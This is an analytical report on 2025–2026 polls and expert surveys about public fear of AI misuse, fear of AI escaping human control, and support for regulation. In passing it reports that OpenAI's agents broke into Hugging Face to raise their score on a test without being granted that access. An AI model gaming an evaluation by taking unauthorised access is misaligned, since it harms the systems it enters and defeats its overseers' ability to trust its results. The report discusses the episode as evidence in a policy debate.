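All four polls found that most people were worried and wanted some kind of restraint, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible because a pause until a safety check is much milder than a permanent stop.

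Many people also have no settled opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, so about half were unsure or did not answer.

### Misuse worries more people than AI acting alone

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. In a CBS News poll that didn't force a choice, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others.

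"Humans" who misuse AI could be foreign spies, criminals, employers, technology companies or the respondent's own government, so these results do not show that Americans fear hostile states more than they fear rogue AI.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, including 43% who thought it very likely (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). This belief was common across demographic groups.

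The 87% is easy to over-read because the question covered 20 years and did not define an attack. If espionage counts, an attack had arguably already happened, since Anthropic had detected the GTG-1002 campaign a few weeks before Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported the result in early October. Gallup also asked how likely an attack was, not how much it worried people. Someone can expect foreign hacking but regard it as a routine problem for the security services, so the 87% cannot be compared with Quinnipiac's 73%.

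In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part, brought up the film *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

### Polls by advocacy groups

Groups that campaign for AI rules commission many of the most quoted polls. The AI Policy Institute, a think-tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people choose to join. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed.

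Agreeing with the second statement means agreeing with two things at once. Someone who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately. Such statements also tend to produce high figures because some people agree with whatever they are shown.

The same survey shows how much wording matters. 63% of respondents chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it.

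The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes a worried answer more likely, as it would in a question about aircraft or medicines.

Independent pollsters find majorities similar in size to those in advocacy groups' polls. Quinnipiac, for example, found 86% support for safety standards. Public support for rules is therefore real, though the advocacy groups' questions probably make it look firmer than it is.

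The AI Policy Institute's figures also seem to support the prediction, drawn from Paul Slovic's work, that people want stricter rules against loss of control than against more familiar dangers. At least 82% of respondents agreed with each of the three statements about control, while about two-thirds of Democrats and Republicans supported cybersecurity requirements for developers. But the statements about control were general principles and the cybersecurity requirements were a specific proposal, which could explain the whole gap.

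Party differences are more informative, because Democrats and Republicans answered the same questions. On loss of control, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to act, so fear of rogue AI is spread fairly evenly between the parties. Republicans were keener on measures against foreign rivals, with 72% favouring export controls compared with 61% of Democrats, the widest party gap in the survey. AP-NORC likewise found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competition with countries like China highly important.

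### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion

Quinnipiac's polls, which repeat the same question, show no jump in concern about AI after July, which suggests that the summer's incidents did not frighten many people. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% in September, so most of the change came before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents were doing.

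In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September figure alone has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

Comparisons between pollsters are less reliable, but they do not suggest a surge either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February 2026, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's chose one of its three answers. Among people in Pew's survey who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly". On that basis, concern about speed was no higher after the incidents than before them.

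Older polls suggest one reason. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans already believed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to an AI Policy Institute poll reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). That left fewer people for a shocking event to convert.

The public gave AI higher priority in 2026. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Support for more regulation grew more slowly between December and October, from 60% to 66%.

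The timing of the increase doesn't quite fit the idea that the Hugging Face break-in caused it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, yet by August the share choosing AI was only 4 points higher than in December. It then rose by 5 points in each of the next two months. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over the danger to humanity, and leading AI companies called for a slowdown, news that 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed. The break-in may have mattered mostly because people giving these warnings could point to it as a real example. Kasperson and colleagues' account of social amplification would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that people respond to whatever leads the news.

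The election campaign was also under way, and candidates were arguing about data centres. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Some of the growth in the priority people give AI is therefore probably unrelated to fear of uncontrolled AI or of hostile foreign use.

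A better test would ask a representative sample the same questions shortly before and after an incident. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close, with surveys of about 1,300 adults in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it is a good baseline for a later survey but cannot measure the reaction to the disclosure.

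### How 56% and 1% can both be right

Two polls reported after the November elections seem to contradict each other. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres either "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when his firm polled people on what drove their votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

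The exit poll let voters rate each issue separately, so a person who voted mainly over grocery prices, and next over corruption, could still call data centres a major factor. The same person would add nothing to AI's total in a poll that asked only for the main reason. In other polls, AI's share shrinks when people can pick fewer issues, which fits this explanation.

| What people could do | Poll | Result for AI |
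|---|---|---|
| Rate it as a factor in their vote | Exit poll, November 2026, in Nazzaro and Frazin | 56% crucial or major (data centres) |
| Choose five priorities | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 21% |
| Choose two top issues | The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL* | 6% |
| Say what drove their vote | Cygnal, November 2026, in Mills | 1% |

The polls differ in date and sample, so the question format does not account for the whole drop. But when respondents can choose only one issue, each issue other than the economy tends to get a small share. In an election-day poll of 1,000 people by the firm J.L. Partners, a third chose the cost of living or the economy and no other issue got more than 9%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026).

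The 56% also looks smaller beside voters' ratings of other issues. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in a separate AP survey called government corruption "crucial" and slightly fewer said so of the cost of living, compared with 23% for data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) called data centres a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue".

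News outlets disagreed about what the exit poll had measured. Nazzaro and Frazin said the 56% referred to data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* said it referred to "AI and data centers". The difference matters because people can dislike data centres for reasons other than distrust of AI. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. When asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the AI industry.

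### Believing in extinction without voting on it

The poll by The Argument, an American magazine, shows most clearly how many voters worry about AI without ranking it as a top issue. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. 25% of all voters said this but left AI out of their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. On these rounded figures, about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, barely more than the 6% of voters overall.

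One possible reason is that a survey answer has no consequences for respondents, so they may say "likely" to express general unease without having considered what the outcome would mean. They may also believe the outcome is likely but expect it long after the next election, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Jain calls public opinion on AI "a curious phenomenon", which is fair, though voters also take other dangers, such as nuclear war, seriously and seldom vote on them.

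Public support for rules is still relevant when salience is low. According to Buchanan, the voters in Cygnal's poll named AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator can therefore please many voters by supporting an AI bill but loses few by letting it die quietly. Large developers have most influence in that situation because they will notice a weakened clause that most voters would miss.

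### Safety against keeping ahead of China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would make the United States fall behind China. Pollsters have asked the public about this trade-off several times, and large majorities usually favor safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the country to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

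The wording of these questions somewhat favors safety, because almost nobody opposes developing AI "responsibly" and neither question mentions what Americans would lose if another country got ahead. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this tradeoff more directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still preferred stricter rules, even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

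Most Americans want AI to be safe and also want their country to lead in developing it. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. In the same poll, 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News found that most people wanted the country to develop AI faster than China and also wanted development to slow down. Both wishes would be met if competing countries slowed down too and the United States stayed ahead, but it cannot bring this about alone.

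The wish to lead is also weaker than the 79% suggests. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on interviews in late June, let respondents choose among several degrees of importance. Only 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 22% considered it not too important or not important at all. Americans also named China rather than the United States as the more advanced country by three to one. If most people with a view think the United States has already lost the lead, the warning that regulation would give it away may not frighten them much.

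People's answers do change when a question describes a rival's action. When Gallup asked whether the United States should develop weapons that use AI to operate autonomously, 39% were in favour and 48% against. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. The 73% share who put safety first in September might fall if China deployed something alarming, and polls with only abstract questions about a Chinese lead can't rule this out.

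### Findings outside the United States

Nearly all the recent polling on these two fears is American. The broadest comparison is a study that the accounting firm KPMG published in February 2023, before any of the incidents discussed here. According to Axios, 71% of people in the study, which covered 17 countries, thought AI regulation was necessary.

The share of people who trusted their government to regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, but 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. China's figure is hard to interpret because people there may be reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster. In the countries with less trust, people who fear AI may want rules and still doubt that officials can write good ones.

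Newer evidence from abroad mostly concerns the AI race between the United States and China. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reported on a survey in which people in important American allies increasingly regarded China as the world's AI leader. Some of them may fear dependence on China and others dependence on America, so American polls cannot be used to infer opinion in Europe or Asia.

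### Whether worried people want more rules

If worry leads people to demand rules, the most worried people should support regulation most. Gallup's 2025 survey offers some evidence of this. Among those who wanted to keep safety rules, 30% trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted development to go as fast as possible. However, distrust of AI's fairness is different from fear of losing control of it.

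Other comparisons suggest that demand for rules depends only loosely on fear. Navigator found that 57% of people who love AI and 62% of its frequent users want more regulation of it, compared with 66% overall. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 56% of all voters. Yet 77% of the younger group wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control, only 7 points below the overall figure.

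Comparisons between age groups also vary from poll to poll. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose steeply with age, reaching 73% among people over 65. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow age. The pollsters asked different questions and recruited people in different ways, and any of these polls could mislead someone trying to work out who is afraid.

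Distrust of technology companies is widespread and may contribute to both fear of AI and support for rules. Three-quarters of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Worry about jobs may also contribute to both. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that worry about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. Navigator found that 49% of people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of the economically confident.

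Researchers can adjust for some of these differences statistically. The Conversation's survey researchers did this and found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats than others of similar party, ideology and background. But they could adjust only for what they had measured, and people may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates did. Similar adjustments could help isolate the link between fear and support for AI rules, though survey experiments test it more directly.

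## What experts and officials say they believe

Many of the most quoted estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest survey. The researchers answered it in December 2024, before any of the agent incidents or the GTG-1002 campaign.

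### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 to take its latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of researchers put the probability at 25% or higher, while almost half put it below 10%.

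The median had been 5% in each earlier survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) report the 2016 and 2022 figures, which come from a slightly different question about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Just 51% of researchers answered 10% or more in 2024, so the median would have been lower if a couple of dozen people had given smaller numbers.

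A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers' estimates in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%.

Like the public, researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When they were asked about the next thirty years, their most common worry was false information, including deepfakes, with 83% substantially or extremely concerned. About 70% were this concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and a similar share worried that authoritarian governments would use AI to control their populations. Fewer, 46%, were this concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

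The same researchers disagreed about whether development should slow down. When AI Impacts asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. About half of them had just put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more. Many researchers evidently take the danger seriously without favoring slower development, perhaps because they also expect large benefits or think that safety research can keep up. In the same survey, 72% wanted more safety research. In 2016, 47% had wanted it to have higher priority, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% in a later survey.

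### Who replies, and to what question

The views of the 90% of invited researchers who did not answer AI Impacts' 2023 survey are unknown. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but it could not check whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than calm ones.

Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who answered a similar question before a talk on the subject. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers in 2023. AI Impacts has a much better sample because it takes names from publication lists instead of relying on interested people to turn up. However, it thinks it probably reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples.

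Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in one of the surveys and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is worth finding out whether most researchers consider the risk real. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four wordings produced similar answers in 2023, three with a median of 5% and one with 10%. One loaded phrase is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though all four wordings share the vagueness that van Erven objects to.

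On other subjects, a question's wording greatly affects the answers. In 2024 the surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Its researchers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If experts' answers can vary that much on what sounds like nearly the same question, their extinction estimates deserve similar caution.

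Researchers working with Responsible AI UK, a research programme, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse, according to the programme's article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The article presents this as a corrective to hype about extinction, but a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening. Voters, too, can expect extinction and rank the cost of living higher.

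Few surveys of researchers are recent enough to reflect the summer of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October, and 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, says more than half wanted to slow or stop them. Both figures can be correct if some researchers wanted to stop these systems altogether. With 103 people, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the survey cannot show that the incidents changed researchers' minds.

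### Panels that forecast

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were.

Dangerous capabilities came first at 21.5%, with weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A "catastrophic outcome" here could be either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could cause such a loss without killing anyone, so these percentages are not comparable with estimates of extinction. They also don't show which of the two fears experts consider more serious,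 because the first category mixes misalignment with weapons development and hacking and so overlaps heavily with the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. Its members make specific predictions that the institute can later check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

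Some of the panel's calmer forecasts have turned out too cautious. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. This is a good reason to distrust the experts' forecasts of AI's abilities, but it does not show that they underestimate the danger, which also depends on how models behave and how well people control them.

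### Where experts and the public differ

Experts expected more AI progress than the public did on 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Experts also expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

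Yet the public is much gloomier than experts about AI's effects. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. People who fear AI therefore do not necessarily overestimate how fast it is improving. Many seem to doubt that they will share in the benefits or that companies will behave well.

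The two groups agree more closely on regulation. In the same Pew survey, 58% of adults and 56% of experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of American voters and AI experts that likewise found that both groups favoured regulation, although voters thought large-scale harms were more likely and more serious. Fear alone does not seem to explain the demand for regulation, since the experts were less worried but did not want noticeably less of it.

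Researchers and the American public both worry more about misuse than about loss of control, but pollsters have mostly asked them different questions, so a closer comparison is unreliable. They differ more clearly over speed, with most Americans saying AI was developing too fast and only a third of researchers preferring a slower pace.

### Officials

The best survey of officials covers local officials in the United States, who have little direct power over AI. Hatz and colleagues surveyed random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and townships, and received 524 replies in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share expecting AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

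No AI disaster had occurred between the surveys, so a product that made AI familiar may have been enough to change opinions. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, and they questioned different officials each year. More than half of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

The officials' fears are only partly relevant here because the main results do not cover AI escaping human control. Large majorities expected more surveillance and misinformation, and 56% expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely. The difference between the parties is most informative because it shows that politicians can share a fear and still disagree about whether government should act on it. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most harms and benefits, but Democrats consistently wanted more regulation, by 84% to 68% in 2023.

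Outsiders know very little about what national officials privately believe. Hatz and colleagues had found only one earlier survey of American policymakers' views on AI, and that survey, like their own, covered local officials. A senator's speech shows what the senator wants colleagues, voters and donors to hear. When every member of a committee sounds alarmed about China, some may be afraid and others may see no advantage in disagreeing. Government support for a scientific report does not establish what officials believe either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that backed it.

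Security services' published assessments mostly concern people and states. The American intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment said China almost certainly had a strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Loss of control over AI comes up less often. In an October 2025 speech, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that his service also had to consider autonomous systems that might evade human control, though he said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario. Preparing for unlikely threats is part of a security service's job, so it may study a threat that it considers unlikely.

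### Letters, a resignation and an executive's appeal

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people could sign it while disagreeing about both. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

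Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention in September. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and when he resigned he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post that received 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down in public.

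Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades predicts that people sound more alarmed in public than in private, and Coxon claims almost the reverse. His colleagues' reaction fits the theory better, because several researchers spoke out within days. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Coxon's post may have made it easier to admit an old fear, or it may have drawn out only those already willing to talk.

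Hubinger's estimate changed as others repeated it. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary above it places the danger within "this decade", which would leave only about four years.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough. He believes the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate, because any of them could stop on its own, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

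These acts are good evidence that some people mean what they say. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter or answering a survey, so Coxon's departure is stronger evidence of sincerity than his signature would have been. An executive's appeal is harder to interpret, partly because critics suspect that such warnings also serve the company. None of these acts shows how common the belief is, because a list of signatories omits people who read the letter and declined to sign, and employees who are content with their work rarely announce it.

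The nonprofit Palisade Research had the same problem when it filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Irving put the chance of extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that the group is unrepresentative because it recruited through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews can explain why an insider might be afraid, but measuring how many insiders are afraid would require a survey of the companies' whole staff.

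### The sceptics' case

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some estimated the chance of extinction and others the chance of something broader. The 46% listed for Paul Christiano, for example, is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

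The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. They argue that extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no accepted theory to calculate from, so the estimates are guesses expressed as percentages. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove the predictions wrong. Hinton considers 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but even he concedes that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

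Repetition can make a guess look like a finding. When researchers put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, and the models agreed with each other far more closely than human experts do. The models probably got the number from their training data, which includes published surveys that human researchers also read.

The sceptics also doubt that a clever AI system would lead to disaster. LeCun argues that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI's power depends on what people let it do, and that organisations adopt new technology slowly and can monitor or restrict it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also trained as a biologist, told Scripps News that an AI system that tried to make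 a deadly virus would probably fail, because every ingredient, temperature and step has to be right.

The best reply to LeCun is that a system can cause harm without any desire to dominate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score on a test. The break-in also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since nobody had decided to give the agents that access, although better monitoring would probably have stopped them, as the two would expect. The researcher Thomas Larsen answers Xing's objection by arguing that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That is possible, but the person would still face the practical difficulties that stopped most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial.

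Experts who doubt that AI will cause human extinction can still see other dangers. Kapoor expects AI to give cyberattackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years, because defences take time to adapt, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Sceptics and alarmed experts therefore hold fairly similar views on cyberattacks.

The objection to the numbers is the strongest of these arguments, but it counts against low estimates as well as high ones. LeCun has no record of past events to support 0.01% either. Governments also prepare for wars and epidemics whose probability nobody can calculate. But they cannot sensibly choose a policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is 10% rather than 1%. A duty to report dangerous incidents is a small enough burden to justify at either figure, while a long ban on new models is much harder to defend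 if nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

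## Experiments that change the message and measure support for rules

Polls cannot show whether fear makes people want rules, because something else, such as distrust of technology companies, may cause both. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose researchers pick 1,000 people at random from a group of 2,000 and give them a frightening article about AI. The readers and the non-readers will then include roughly equal numbers of people who distrust companies, worry about their jobs or voted for each party. If the readers end up more supportive of rules, either the article caused the difference or it arose by chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

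Randomization isolates the effect of the article, which may differ from the effect of fear. An article also supplies facts, quotes authorities and may hint that a solution exists, and any of these could change a reader's mind.

### Choosing between invented proposals

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between invented proposals for regulating AI, whose features the researchers combined at random (a conjoint design). Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety against AI harms, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

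Every participant chose between two proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. When someone picks an international safety rule written by a government, that single choice doesn't show which of those features they liked. But there were more than 128,000 choices, and safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to come with each of the other features. If people picked safety proposals more often, the purpose itself must have attracted them.

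People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Whether governments or firms wrote the rules and whether the rules were national or international each made a difference of only about 3 points. About 39% of participants failed an attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

Respondents could not choose to have no regulation, so the gap cannot show how many people want any rules. They separately rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their answers show that wanting regulation differs from putting safety first.

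| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 |

People in China agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation and had the weakest preference for safety. Their 1.3-point gap is not statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time if they had no preference. India's gap also falls just short of significance. Both gaps are significant without the weights that Lundgren and Tallberg used to make the samples match each country's population, so people in both countries may slightly prefer safety.

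Chinese participants cared much more about who writes the rules, preferring governments to firms by about 10 points. They were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. So for many of them, regulating AI may mainly mean having the state direct a technology they welcome, and only secondarily mean protecting people from harm. American polls that treat support for regulation as a sign of fear would be misleading if repeated in China.

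### Perceived risk was not assigned at random

Before making any choices, participants rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Those on the risk side preferred safety over innovation by a clearly wider margin than those on the opportunity side. People who found AI's consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, also preferred safety more strongly.

This is what we would expect if fear leads people to demand protective rules. But the researchers randomized only which proposals people saw, not how afraid they were, so the comparison between worried and unworried people has the same weakness as an ordinary poll. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that perceived risk shapes preferences, which is more than their design can show.

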